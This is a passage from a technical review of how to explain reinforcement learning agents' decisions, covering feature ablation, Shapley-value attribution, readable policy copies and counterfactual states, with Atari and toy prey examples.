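For the either-signal prey, removing one signal at a time has almost no effect, which wrongly suggests that neither signal causes the flight. Removing both signals stops it. For the predator-only prey, removing x1 is enough. For the both-signals prey, by contrast, each signal seems to account for the entire flight, so the two effects add up to about twice the actual total.

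The obvious remedy is to remove features in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. With ten features, there are 10 single removals, 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. Experimenters therefore usually have to guess which features might stand in for each other, and correlations in the training data are a good place to start.

### What to put in the gap

For this policy, x1 = 0 means that no predator is near, and no value of x1 means "unknown". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information, from "spoofing", which replaces it with false information. Setting x1 to 0 while a predator is near is therefore spoofing rather than deletion.

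Other replacements give different results. The next table shows what happens when only x1, which is 1 in a fifth of training states, is replaced and the neighbour signal stays on.

| Replacement for x1 | Either-signal prey flees | Predator-only prey flees |
|---|---|---|
| None (x1 stays 1) | 0.9999997 | 0.9933 |
| Zero | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| Average value, 0.2 | 0.9991 | 0.0474 |
| Random sample from training | 0.9946 | 0.2040 |
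| Random sample from states where x2 = 1 | 0.9999997 | 0.9933 |

The average of x1 is one fifth, a value x1 never takes because the predator signal is either present or absent. A random sample always gives x1 a value it can take, but often in an impossible combination with other features, such as a fleeing neighbour with no predator. Random sampling also needs many draws to give a stable result, and *BASED-XAI* (2022) criticises an earlier study for using only ten.

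The last row uses the cautious method, which draws x1 only from states that match the rest of the observation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes this as one way to avoid inputs that never occurred in training. But in training x1 is always 1 when x2 is 1, so the replacement changes nothing, and the predator signal gets no credit even for the prey that responds only to that signal. The method measures what x1 adds to the information in the other features, which is nothing here, so it fails where threat cues are hardest to separate.

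With images, the experimenter can hide an object by painting over it with the background. As long as the background is plain, each frame then looks like a real one without the object. A list of numbers has no background, so the slot for a missing animal must still contain some value. Mi and colleagues used zeros for their prey, which could have meant several things. Blurring such a list is even worse because it mixes unrelated quantities, such as a distance and a speed. *BASED-XAI* warns that blurring can produce data extremely unlike anything in training.

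### Lost information or a strange input

An agent may start to lose after a feature is masked because it needed that feature or because the altered input is unusual. *BASED-XAI* quotes Hooker and colleagues, who argue that it is impossible to tell which without retraining.

The second effect can be large. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. One of their variations stops all the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this variation on agents from six training algorithms, which had scored between 27 and 34 in the original game. Four of the six now scored 0 or close to it, one scored about 8, and only the agents trained with IMPALA did as well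 as before, with 35. The cars were still on the screen and crossing had become trivial, so the agents weren't missing any information they needed. If the experimenters had hidden the cars instead and got the same scores, they might have concluded too quickly that the agents depended on seeing them.

A fall in score could reflect poor adaptation to a harder game, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues chose mostly variations that make the games easier. They checked this with human players, who improved in 13 of 15 games. They take the agents' failures as evidence of shortcuts. They may well be right, but a game that is easier for people can still produce observations very unlike those the network was trained on, and a score of 0 doesn't show which feature caused the failure.

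One useful control is to make an equally strange change to something irrelevant, which shows whether any alteration makes the agent fail. Beylier and colleagues also recoloured the score display and a wall in Breakout for this reason. Matching the number of pixels doesn't guarantee that two changes are equally strange, but if the agent plays as usual after one of them, general confusion is a much less likely explanation for its failure after the other.

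An agent that does nothing is another useful comparison. In Freeway it would score 0, and most of the agents facing stopped cars scored little or no more than that. If a masked prey loses as much as a prey that stands still, it has probably stopped responding to the danger. If it loses more, the mask is making it do something harmful, which suggests that the mask confuses it or gives it false information. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues use a random agent in a similar way. They subtract its score from the trained agent's in both the original and the altered game, then compare the two differences.

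Training a new agent on the altered game is also worthwhile, because it tests whether an agent can do well there at all. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. When Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, their agents' average score fell from 1,838 to 0. New agents trained in that version also scored 0, while human players averaged 12,200. The change had removed the agents' easiest source of reward, so the original agents' score of 0 is very weak evidence about which parts of the screen they used.

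### Masking a policy or training another

Retraining without the feature avoids giving the policy unfamiliar input, because the new policy is trained only on observations that lack the feature. But as with Mi and colleagues' prey, retraining tests whether some policy could do without the feature, while masking tests whether the original policy uses it. The results can differ because a policy may depend on a feature that others do well without, or ignore one that any good policy would need.

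*Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) describes a controller that learned to bow a simulated string by imitation, not reinforcement. The experimenters retrained it from scratch with each group of inputs left out in turn, for 16 combinations of string and network design, and measured how much of the time the string vibrated properly. Leaving out the controller's previous commands reduced that time in 14 of the 16 combinations. Leaving out four measurements of the string's state reduced it by 12.4 points on the A string and 10.8 on the E string, but improved the playing on the G string. The actions the controller learned to imitate did not depend on the string's state, so the results show how an extra input helps or hinders the fitting of a controller. The paper states that they do not measure what the input contributes as feedback once the controller is trained.

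Beylier and colleagues used retraining to study a redundant cue. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The agents' saliency scores were higher for the sense of the arm's own position than for vision, which made sense because the buttons never moved. New agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm had significantly more saliency on the buttons, but they scored far worse, −4.5 against 76.4. So the training conditions affect which cue an agent learns to use. The direct test of whether the original agents reached for remembered positions would be to move the buttons in front of those agents.

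*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses retraining as a control for tests on the original policy. It trains one network with randomly chosen features masked in each episode. The network also receives the list of masked features, so it can distinguish a missing value from a real 0, and it learns a policy for each set of features. The method then changes one feature in a chosen state and lets both the original agent and these policies continue from there. If every policy fails, the change may have made the task impossible. If the original fails but a policy trained without some feature succeeds, the original was probably relying on a misleading cue.

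They tried this on a simulated taxi whose observation included a description of the passenger that normally corresponded to one destination. They scrambled the destination during training, which produced an agent that relied on the description instead. The method examined 16 states and flagged four, the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. In a second test, it detected an agent that followed the car in front through a red light.

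In both cases the researchers had planted the fault and tried only three or four sets of features. Their method of choosing states would also need to change for studies of escape. It selects states with a higher value than any state the agent could reach next, which usually means the agent is about to collect a reward. A prey with a predator behind it would rarely be in such a state, because getting away leads to a state of higher value.

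### The enemy paddle in Pong

Researchers have used both masking and retraining to study the game Pong. Two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down, and the first to score 21 points wins. They report the result as the difference between the two scores, which ranges from −21 to 21.

Neuwirth and Riley (2021) reported the first sign of a problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, after building their own version of the game for an exhibit. Their agent learned to beat a scripted opponent that always followed the ball, but it did no better than random play against people or against an opponent that moved at random whenever the ball was heading for the agent. They suspected that the agent used the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to where the ball was. The ball was only 2 pixels wide, and an agent they trained with a larger ball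 outscored the others and could compete with a human.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came across the same shortcut in Atari Pong, where nobody had noticed it before. They had designed agents whose decisions a person can follow. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. The tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

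The Atari opponent, or "enemy", follows the ball's height with a small delay. When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, so the enemy's paddle may be the more reliable cue.

Ordinary image-based agents won by 16.4 points on average, and saliency maps highlighted their own paddle, the ball and the enemy. The maps suggested that the agents watched the ball in order to hit it and the enemy in order to aim past it. When the experimenters made the enemy invisible without changing how it played, both the image-based agents and the readable ones dropped to the level of random play, which loses by 20.7 points. The maps correctly showed that the enemy mattered, but they could not show what the agents used it for.

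Retraining led to the opposite conclusion about the same feature. Readable agents trained without the enemy in their list of objects won the original game by 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for those trained with it, and could also play when the enemy was invisible. An agent therefore doesn't need to see the enemy to play Pong, although the agents trained with the enemy visible could not play when it was hidden.

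The hidden-enemy test leaves two doubts. A screen with only one paddle was new to the image-based agents, so it may have confused them. Even if the missing information was the cause, the agents may have needed both the enemy and the ball, like the prey that flees only when it receives both signals. Hiding the ball and leaving the enemy visible would help settle the second doubt, because an agent that relies only on the enemy's paddle should still be able to play.

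A second variation, LazyEnemy, deals with most of the first doubt. The program holds the enemy still from the moment it hits the ball until the agent returns the ball. Nothing on the screen changes in shape or colour, but the enemy's position no longer indicates the ball's height while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The situation is still somewhat unfamiliar, because in training the enemy hardly ever stayed still while the ball moved away from it. Any test that separates two cues that always matched in training will be unfamiliar in this way.

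Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues ran this test with several of the right controls:

| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained on the original | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Agents trained on LazyEnemy | not reported | 18.1 |
| Human players | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | not reported | −20.1 |

The variation is playable, and people did about as well as before. The original agents lost heavily but won about 8 points a game, compared with about 1 for random play. They may have made some use of the ball, or they may have followed the enemy's frozen paddle and been lucky, since a ball hit at a shallow angle arrives near the height where that paddle stopped.

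LazyEnemy also tests something that hiding the paddle does not. A hidden enemy gives no information about the ball, while a lazy one gives false information. An agent that can use either cue might manage perfectly well with the enemy hidden, yet still be misled when the paddle is visible and in the wrong place. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, found agents of this sort when they trained on different versions of the screen:

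| What the agent receives | Original | Enemy hidden | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 21 | not reported | −4.4 |
| Objects only, background removed | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 21 | 11.3 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 21 | 21 | 8.3 |
| A separate layer for each type | 21 | 21 | 12.4 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −20.9 | −21 |

All four kinds of agent that received a simplified picture played perfectly with the enemy hidden, but LazyEnemy cost three of them between 9 and 13 points. The first test alone would have suggested that these three ignored the enemy. They behaved somewhat like the either-signal prey, whose second cue goes unnoticed if the experimenter only removes cues. Scores varied widely, from −1 to 20 among the agents that received separate layers, so some agents may have depended on the enemy far more than others. Blüml,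 Derstroff and colleagues argue that removing the background led their agents to rely on the ball instead of the enemy. The results for the agents that saw only objects support this well, but those for the other three kinds support it only in part.

The shortcut is common but not inevitable. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues repeated the LazyEnemy test with their six algorithms. Agents trained with four of them won the original game by 18 to 20 points but lost the modified game by 15 to 18. Agents trained with a fifth, C51, went from winning by 5 to losing by 13. IMPALA's agents still won, by 6 points instead of 9, a difference within the margin of error. Ranking the agents by their original scores would have put IMPALA's below four sets of agents that lost once the enemy stopped following the ball.

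## Dividing credit among features with Shapley values

Removing features one at a time is misleading when they can stand in for each other or work only together. Shapley values deal with this by adding the features back in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members.

### The formula

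Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote needs a majority, so any two parties can win it together and none can win alone. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, and the credit goes to the party that gives the coalition a majority. That is always the second party to join. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, even C.

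To explain an action, features take the place of parties, and the probability of the action takes the place of the vote. Let v(C) be the probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in the set C. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins C. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. With two features, the formula reduces to

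φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

where ∅ means that the agent knows nothing. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Linearity: if a policy is a mixture of two others, each feature's score is the same mixture of its scores for those two.
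- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that never makes any difference gets zero.

(Beechey and colleagues write that nullity follows from the other three. It doesn't, because splitting the total equally among all the features satisfies those three and still rewards features that do nothing.)

The axioms determine how to divide the credit for a given v, but not how to choose v. A policy has an output for "predator near, neighbour fleeing" but none for "predator near, neighbour unknown", and the formula needs both. Whoever computes the attributions therefore has to decide how the policy would act on partial information, and this decision can affect the result more than any of the axioms.

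### Two rules for missing features

One option, the background rule, works like random replacement in an ablation. It fills in the unknown features with values from randomly chosen states in the agent's experience, whether or not they fit the known features, and averages the policy's output.

The alternative is to average over the states the agent visits that match the known features:

π_C(a|s) = Σ p^π(s′|s_C) π(a|s′)

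Here s_C stands for the known feature values, and p^π(s′|s_C) is the share of the agent's visits to states with those values that are visits to s′. This visited-states rule uses the policy's output only in states the agent visits.

(Many papers call the background rule "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the visited-states rule "conditional" or "on-manifold". It is safer to check the formulas than the labels. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, pair the conditional average with "off-manifold" in their abstract and with "on-manifold" in their equations.)

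The toy prey show how much the choice matters. Both signals are on in 20% of training states and off in the other 80%. The table shows why each prey flees when both signals are on, with flight probabilities rounded to 0 or 1.

| What the prey knows | Either-signal prey, background rule | Predator-only prey, background rule | Both-signals prey, background rule | All three, visited-states rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
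| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predator signal (x1) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Neighbour signal (x2) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (x1, x2) | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

For the predator-only prey, the background rule gives x1 a score of ½(1 − 0.2) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.8 and x2 a score of zero, which is correct because this prey ignores its neighbour. The visited-states rule gives the neighbour half the credit. Whenever a neighbour flees in training, a predator is near and the prey runs, so x2 predicts the prey's action as well as x1 does. The visited-states rule gives identical scores to any policies that act alike in every state they visit, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

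The background rule also has a limitation, which is that it gives the either-signal prey and the both-signals prey the same scores even though one needs only a single signal and the other needs both. The rows above the scores show this difference, but it is lost in the averaging. Anyone who publishes Shapley values for a threatened agent would do well to publish v for the most important sets of features too.

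### Choosing between the rules

The main argument for the background rule is that it always gives zero to a feature the policy never uses. An engineer who plans to block a robot's view of something needs this guarantee. The rule is also easy to apply, because it doesn't require a model of which features go together. Its weakness is that it relies on the policy's behaviour on off-distribution inputs. The whole difference between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0) comes from what the two prey do when a neighbour flees and no predator is near, a situation that never occurs in training.

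Beechey and colleagues prefer the visited-states rule. They argue that a policy's output on an impossible observation can't be interpreted. They also prove that, of all the policies that see only the features in C, the one given by their rule has action probabilities with the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy's. They argue that guaranteeing zero credit for unused features matters little in practice, since neural networks tend to use every input to some degree.

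This last argument is weak. A network that barely responds to the neighbour does technically use it, but someone studying that network would want a score near 0 rather than 0.4. The road-sign example has the same problem. Under the visited-states rule, Beechey and colleagues give the arrow and the distance 0.25 each, because either one is enough to identify the junction. A car that ignores the distance would get the same scores.

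The visited-states rule is suited to prediction. An onlooker can predict whether the prey will run equally well by watching its neighbour or the predator, so equal scores make sense for that purpose. But they don't show what would stop the prey from running. Calculating both rules is useful because they agree when the features are independent. A large gap between them is a sign that some features occur together, and only an experiment that separates those features, like the lazy enemy in Pong, will show which one the policy follows.

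Under both rules, a feature that never varied gets a Shapley value of zero. Brick colour in Breakout would get zero, for example, because the bricks always have the same colours. But when Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, some of their agents lost nearly all their reward.

### SHAP

Most people who calculate Shapley values use SHAP, a method and Python package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. The simplest of its several approximations draws a random order of the features and a random background state. It replaces every feature that comes after feature i with its value from the background state, then runs the policy twice, once with the real value of i and once with the background value. The average difference between the two outputs approaches the Shapley value of i as the number of draws grows.

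Kernel SHAP instead samples many sets of features, estimates v(C) for each set C, and chooses the scores whose sum over each set comes closest to v(C) − v(∅). The fit gives most weight to very small and very large sets, which show a feature's effect when almost none or almost all of the other features are present. With ten features, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. DeepSHAP is a faster version for neural networks. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually calculate the scores for every state in one or more episodes to see what a policy depends on overall.

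Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that the package implements only the background rule, so the researchers who applied it to traffic lights, drones and power grids assumed, perhaps unknowingly, that features were independent. Some also used it to explain the number of the chosen action, which is meaningless when the numbers are just labels. If 0 means flee left, 1 means stay and 2 means flee right, a prey that flees left half the time and right half the time has an average action of 1, which means "stay". Explaining the probability of each action separately avoids this problem.

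Averaging the scores over an agent's experience can also mislead. Beechey and colleagues prove that under the visited-states rule, a feature's average contribution to the probability of any action is exactly zero. For the toy prey, each signal scores 0.4 in the 20% of states with a threat and −0.1 in the 80% without one, so its average is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. Researchers therefore often average the scores' absolute values, which loses the direction of the effect, or average only over selected states. For a study of fleeing, the obvious choice is the states in which something threatens the agent. Rachum and colleagues propose a related extension that would attribute a recurring pattern of behaviour, rather than a single action, to features, but they have not implemented it.

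### Three scores for one feature

Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), applies the same formula to the action, the return and the predicted return, changing only v. The 2023 version introduced the scores for return, and the 2025 version put all three into one framework.

In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid starts in a corner or in the square east of it, with equal probability. From the corner it must go east once and then north three times to reach the goal, and from every other square it goes north. Each action loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns it 10, and walking into a wall leaves it where it is. The two features are the agent's coordinates, x and y. Beechey and colleagues calculate how each coordinate affects the return from the corner, and the other two columns apply their definitions to the same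 square.

| What the agent or onlooker knows in the corner | Probability of going east | Return collected | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of x | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| Shapley value of y | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

If the agent observes no features, it acts as it does on average and goes east one time in seven. It then needs an average of seven attempts to leave the corner and three more steps to reach the goal, for a return of 10 − 10 = 0. If it observes only x, it can only be in the corner, so it goes east at once and gets a return of 6. If it observes only y, it could be in either of two squares, one twice as common as the other, and it goes east a third of the time.

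The x-coordinate raises the agent's return because it helps the agent act well, but it lowers the predicted return because it shows that the agent is as far from the goal as it can be. This reversal should be common for agents in danger. Seeing a predator raises the return a prey collects, because the prey can escape, but it lowers the return that anyone would predict. If SHAP gives the predator signal a negative score when run on the value function, that doesn't mean the signal hurts the agent.

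True information can also lower the return. In the square next to the corner, the Shapley value of y for the return is −0.17. An agent that knows only its row cannot rule out being in the corner, so it goes east into a wall more often than it would if it knew nothing.

During training, Li and colleagues attribute the agent's value estimate to features of its observations and give the influential features more weight in policy updates. They report better returns on three control tasks. The weighting may well help an agent learn, but the attributions show which features affect the value estimate, and the policy can depend on different ones.

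People can misinterpret even correct scores. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 paper accidentally swapped the scores for x and y in a simulated taxi and interpreted the swapped scores. They handle a later case better by testing their interpretation. In Minesweeper, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative scores for return, which suggested that seeing these squares made the agent more likely to open them. They then calculated each square's contribution to the probability that the agent would open it. The contributions were positive, as expected.

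### The cost of exact values

The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature. The 16 squares of that Minesweeper board give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets. Computing v for each set can require averaging over all of the game's roughly 175,000 states, so a single explanation could take more than 11 billion operations. Grouping features reduces the number of sets. Mi and colleagues' prey observe up to twelve other animals, and treating each animal as one feature leaves 4,096 sets, although the scores then can't separate the effect of an animal's position from that of its orientation.

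The visited-states rule is also hard to apply to continuous features, such as the distance to a predator. The agent will almost never have visited two states with exactly the same distance, so the rule has no matching states to average over without some model of which states are similar.

Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate the scores. One network receives an observation with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Different states can look the same once masked, so the network learns the average of their action probabilities, which is what the visited-states rule requires. A second network learns to output the Shapley values, using the same kind of weighted fit as Kernel SHAP. A final correction makes the scores add up to the right total. Explaining the return requires another network, which estimates how well the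 agent would do if it lost some features in only one state.

They checked the method on a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the masked policy, the return with missing features and the final scores. Errors in the earlier networks carried over into the later ones. An average squared error of 0.01 would still allow every score in one state out of 50 to be wrong by 0.7. For an agent that is rarely in danger, the large errors could be in the states that matter most, especially because the networks train on states in proportion to how often the agent visits them.

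In larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features and up to 280 billion states, the second network needed between 700,000 and 800,000 training updates each time. It is encouraging that the amount of training did not grow much with the size of the game, but this is not evidence that the network is accurate. Nobody can calculate the exact values at that size, and Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training loss shows only that the second network has learned to match the first one's approximations.

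A simpler variant drops the first network. Each time it needs a value for v, it picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. These values are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v.

### Readable copies of a policy

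A Shapley value explains one action in one state. Some researchers have tried to turn many of these values into a simple rule that a person can read and that acts as the original agent does. Li, Siddique and Cao proposed the first of these methods, SILVER, in 2025. It calculates the Shapley values for many states and groups states with similar values into clusters, one per action. It then finds states on the border between clusters and fits a linear equation to them. This equation is the readable policy, with one action on each side of the line.

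SILVER handles only two actions, because it assumes that states with similar scores call for the same action. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extended it by labeling each border state with the action the original policy would take there. They also tried decision trees and logistic regression. In Ms. Pac-Man, the nine actions form 36 pairs, which gave 36 border states. That is very little data for reconstructing a policy for a whole maze, and the clustering step doesn't ensure that each cluster corresponds to an action.

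In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) drop the border states. They let the agent play 1,000 episodes, record every state it visits and the action it takes, and fit the simple models to all of these records. They still calculate Shapley values, but only to comment on the policy, not to fit the simple models.

The table gives the return of each model as a percentage of the original agent's, for agents trained with PPO, DQN and A2C.

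| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

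(In the first two games, the A2C agents took the same action in every state, so any model could copy them perfectly.)

Linear regression fails for the same reason as SHAP on action numbers. It predicts a number and rounds it to the nearest action, which treats action 7 as if it lay halfway between actions 6 and 8. The trees do well in the two Atari games, and the best model for the PPO lander nearly matches that agent.

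But a model can match an agent's return without faithfully copying its decisions. In Lunar Lander, logistic regression earned almost twice the DQN agent's return but chose the same action in 73.0% of states. The tree agreed with the agent more often, in 78.0% of states, but earned less than half its return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is sensible for someone who wants to replace the agent with a simpler one, but agreement should come first when the goal is to explain the agent. Even 78% agreement leaves more than a fifth of the agent's decisions unexplained.

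The copies may also be hard to read. The published trees show only three levels of decisions, while the scores above come from the full trees. In the Atari games, the trees use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, rather than objects such as ghosts or walls. One Ms. Pac-Man tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, which doesn't show whether the agent avoids ghosts. The Lunar Lander trees are easier to read because their features are physical quantities. One branch of the PPO tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling quickly and hardly rotating anticlockwise. Vertical speed also has the largest Shapley values for all three agents.

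Qian and colleagues gave 50 people lists of feature values and asked them to work out what a Ms. Pac-Man decision tree would decide. The questions gave values for features 2, 4 and 12. Those are the features Qian and Zhao's earlier tree uses, with thresholds in the thousands, so the study seems to have tested the tree built from 36 border states, not the one whose return matched the agent's.

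## Changing the situation: counterfactual observations and edited game states

One way to explain an action is to show a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. This is more concrete than Shapley values or readable copies, which describe a policy in numbers or rules that somebody has to interpret. For example, "The prey would have stayed if the predator had been two metres further away" specifies a feature, a direction and an amount, and anyone who can run the policy can check it.

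(Some researchers use "counterfactual" for a different action rather than a different observation. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, for example, simulate what would have followed if the agent had done something else.)

### The smallest change that flips an action

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, give an exact definition of the closest such situation. It applies to agents that always choose the same action in the same state, where the state is a list of separate factors. Some factors are numerical, such as a coordinate, and others are categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states is

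d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ

A minimal counterfactual state is the closest state to the original in which the policy chooses a different action. Several states may tie for closest. The robustness region is the set of states reachable from the original by a series of unit changes, with the policy choosing the same action at every step.

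The same search finds both. It queries the policy on every state one unit from the start, then on the neighbours of those where the action stayed the same, and so on outwards. If every combination of factor values counts as a state, this always finds the nearest counterfactual, because all the earlier states on a shortest path to it are closer to the start and so must still produce the original action.

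In one example, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to pick up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drive to another. The taxi and the passenger are both at landmark R, the destination is Y, and the trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region contains just three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi one square, or the passenger to another landmark, makes the agent drive instead. A good agent should behave this way, since the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is on board.

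But there are four possible destinations, so one of them must also flip the action. It is presumably R, where the passenger already is. The episode ends when a passenger arrives, so the agent never has to act in that state and its output there may be meaningless. The state still meets the definition of a minimal counterfactual. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their regions can include states the agent could never reach from the original one.

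The size of a region is also ambiguous. When the trained taxi agent was driving south towards a passenger, its region contained 125 of the game's 500 states. A half-trained agent in the same state drove the wrong way, and its region contained only one state. At the pickup point, an untrained agent tried to drive into a wall, and its region contained nine states, compared with three for the trained agent. A small region can therefore mean either that the action requires precise conditions or that the policy is erratic, and telling which requires examining the states in the region.

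The choice of units also affects the answer. Moving the taxi across the grid counts as a distance of 4, while moving the passenger to any other landmark counts as 1. If a prey's state included the predator's distance in metres and whether a neighbour was fleeing, the smallest change would often involve the neighbour, because changing a yes-or-no factor never counts as more than 1. Measuring the predator's distance in tens of metres could reverse this.

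For the toy prey, minimal counterfactuals are more informative than Shapley values. In the table, the starting state is (1, 1), where a predator is near and a neighbour is fleeing, and each prey chooses its more probable action.

| | Either-signal prey | Predator-only prey | Both-signals prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the robustness region | (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
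| Minimal counterfactual states | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| Distance | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The background rule gave the either-signal prey and the both-signals prey the same scores, but here the results differ for all three prey. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur in training, however, so a search limited to training states would return (0, 0) for every prey.

### Drawing the alternative

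This kind of search is impractical for images because they have far too many possible states. The smallest change that flips the action may also be the same meaningless speckle that spoils gradient maps. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore trained neural networks to generate counterfactual frames for Atari games in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*.

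An encoder compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and a generator redraws the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. A third network is trained to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The 16 numbers should then describe only what doesn't affect the action, so the generator has to infer the rest from the probabilities. To show when the agent would choose another action, the method keeps the 16 numbers and gives the generator new probabilities that favour that action. In one pair of Space Invaders frames, an enemy disappears and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting.

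Olson and colleagues first tested whether their generated frames looked real. Thirty people rated images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a cut-down version of the generator 1.93. The difference of almost a point between real and generated frames was not statistically significant.

In a second study, 60 people watched two Space Invaders agents with similar scores and tried to identify the flawed one, which couldn't see its own ship. Half then saw generated counterfactuals. The others saw real frames in which the agent had acted differently, chosen from 25 million because the agent's internal representations of them were closest to that of the original frame.

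| Images shown | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Closest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Guessing would identify both the right agent and the right flaw 12.5% of the time. The real frames were realistic, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once, such as extra aliens or a new game. People couldn't tell which difference mattered.

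The generated frames clearly helped, but apparently not by showing what would change the agent's action. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) ran the method on the same two agents and fed the resulting frames back to them. The normal agent chose the intended action 18% of the time and the flawed agent 17%, about the rate expected from random choice among the game's six actions. People could still find the flaw because the generator never moved the ship in the flawed agent's frames, and an agent probably ignores an object that stays put while everything else changes. The study therefore shows that people can use these images to spot an ignored object, which is easier than working out why an agent acted as it did.

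Huber and colleagues' method targets the agent's action more directly. They sort frames into groups by the action the agent takes in them, then train a generator to translate frames from one group to another, much as other generators turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. The training rewards frames that look real, that a second network classifies as belonging to the intended action, and that yield the original when translated back.

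These frames produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method, but for some agents more than half of the explanations were still false. One reason may be that the generator learns from a network that imitates the agent, not from the agent itself. The agents also normally receive four successive frames, which show motion, whereas the generator draws only one. The researchers repeated that frame four times, so the agent's input showed no motion. This seriously limits the method for studying threats, because whether a ghost is dangerous depends partly on where it is heading.

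For their user study, Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: the game's ordinary points, points only for eating power pills, or one point for each step without being killed by a ghost. People saw five frames for each agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They averaged 0.80 out of 3 with no counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method's and 1.65 with the new ones. The counterfactuals didn't help them choose which agent to use for scoring points or for surviving.

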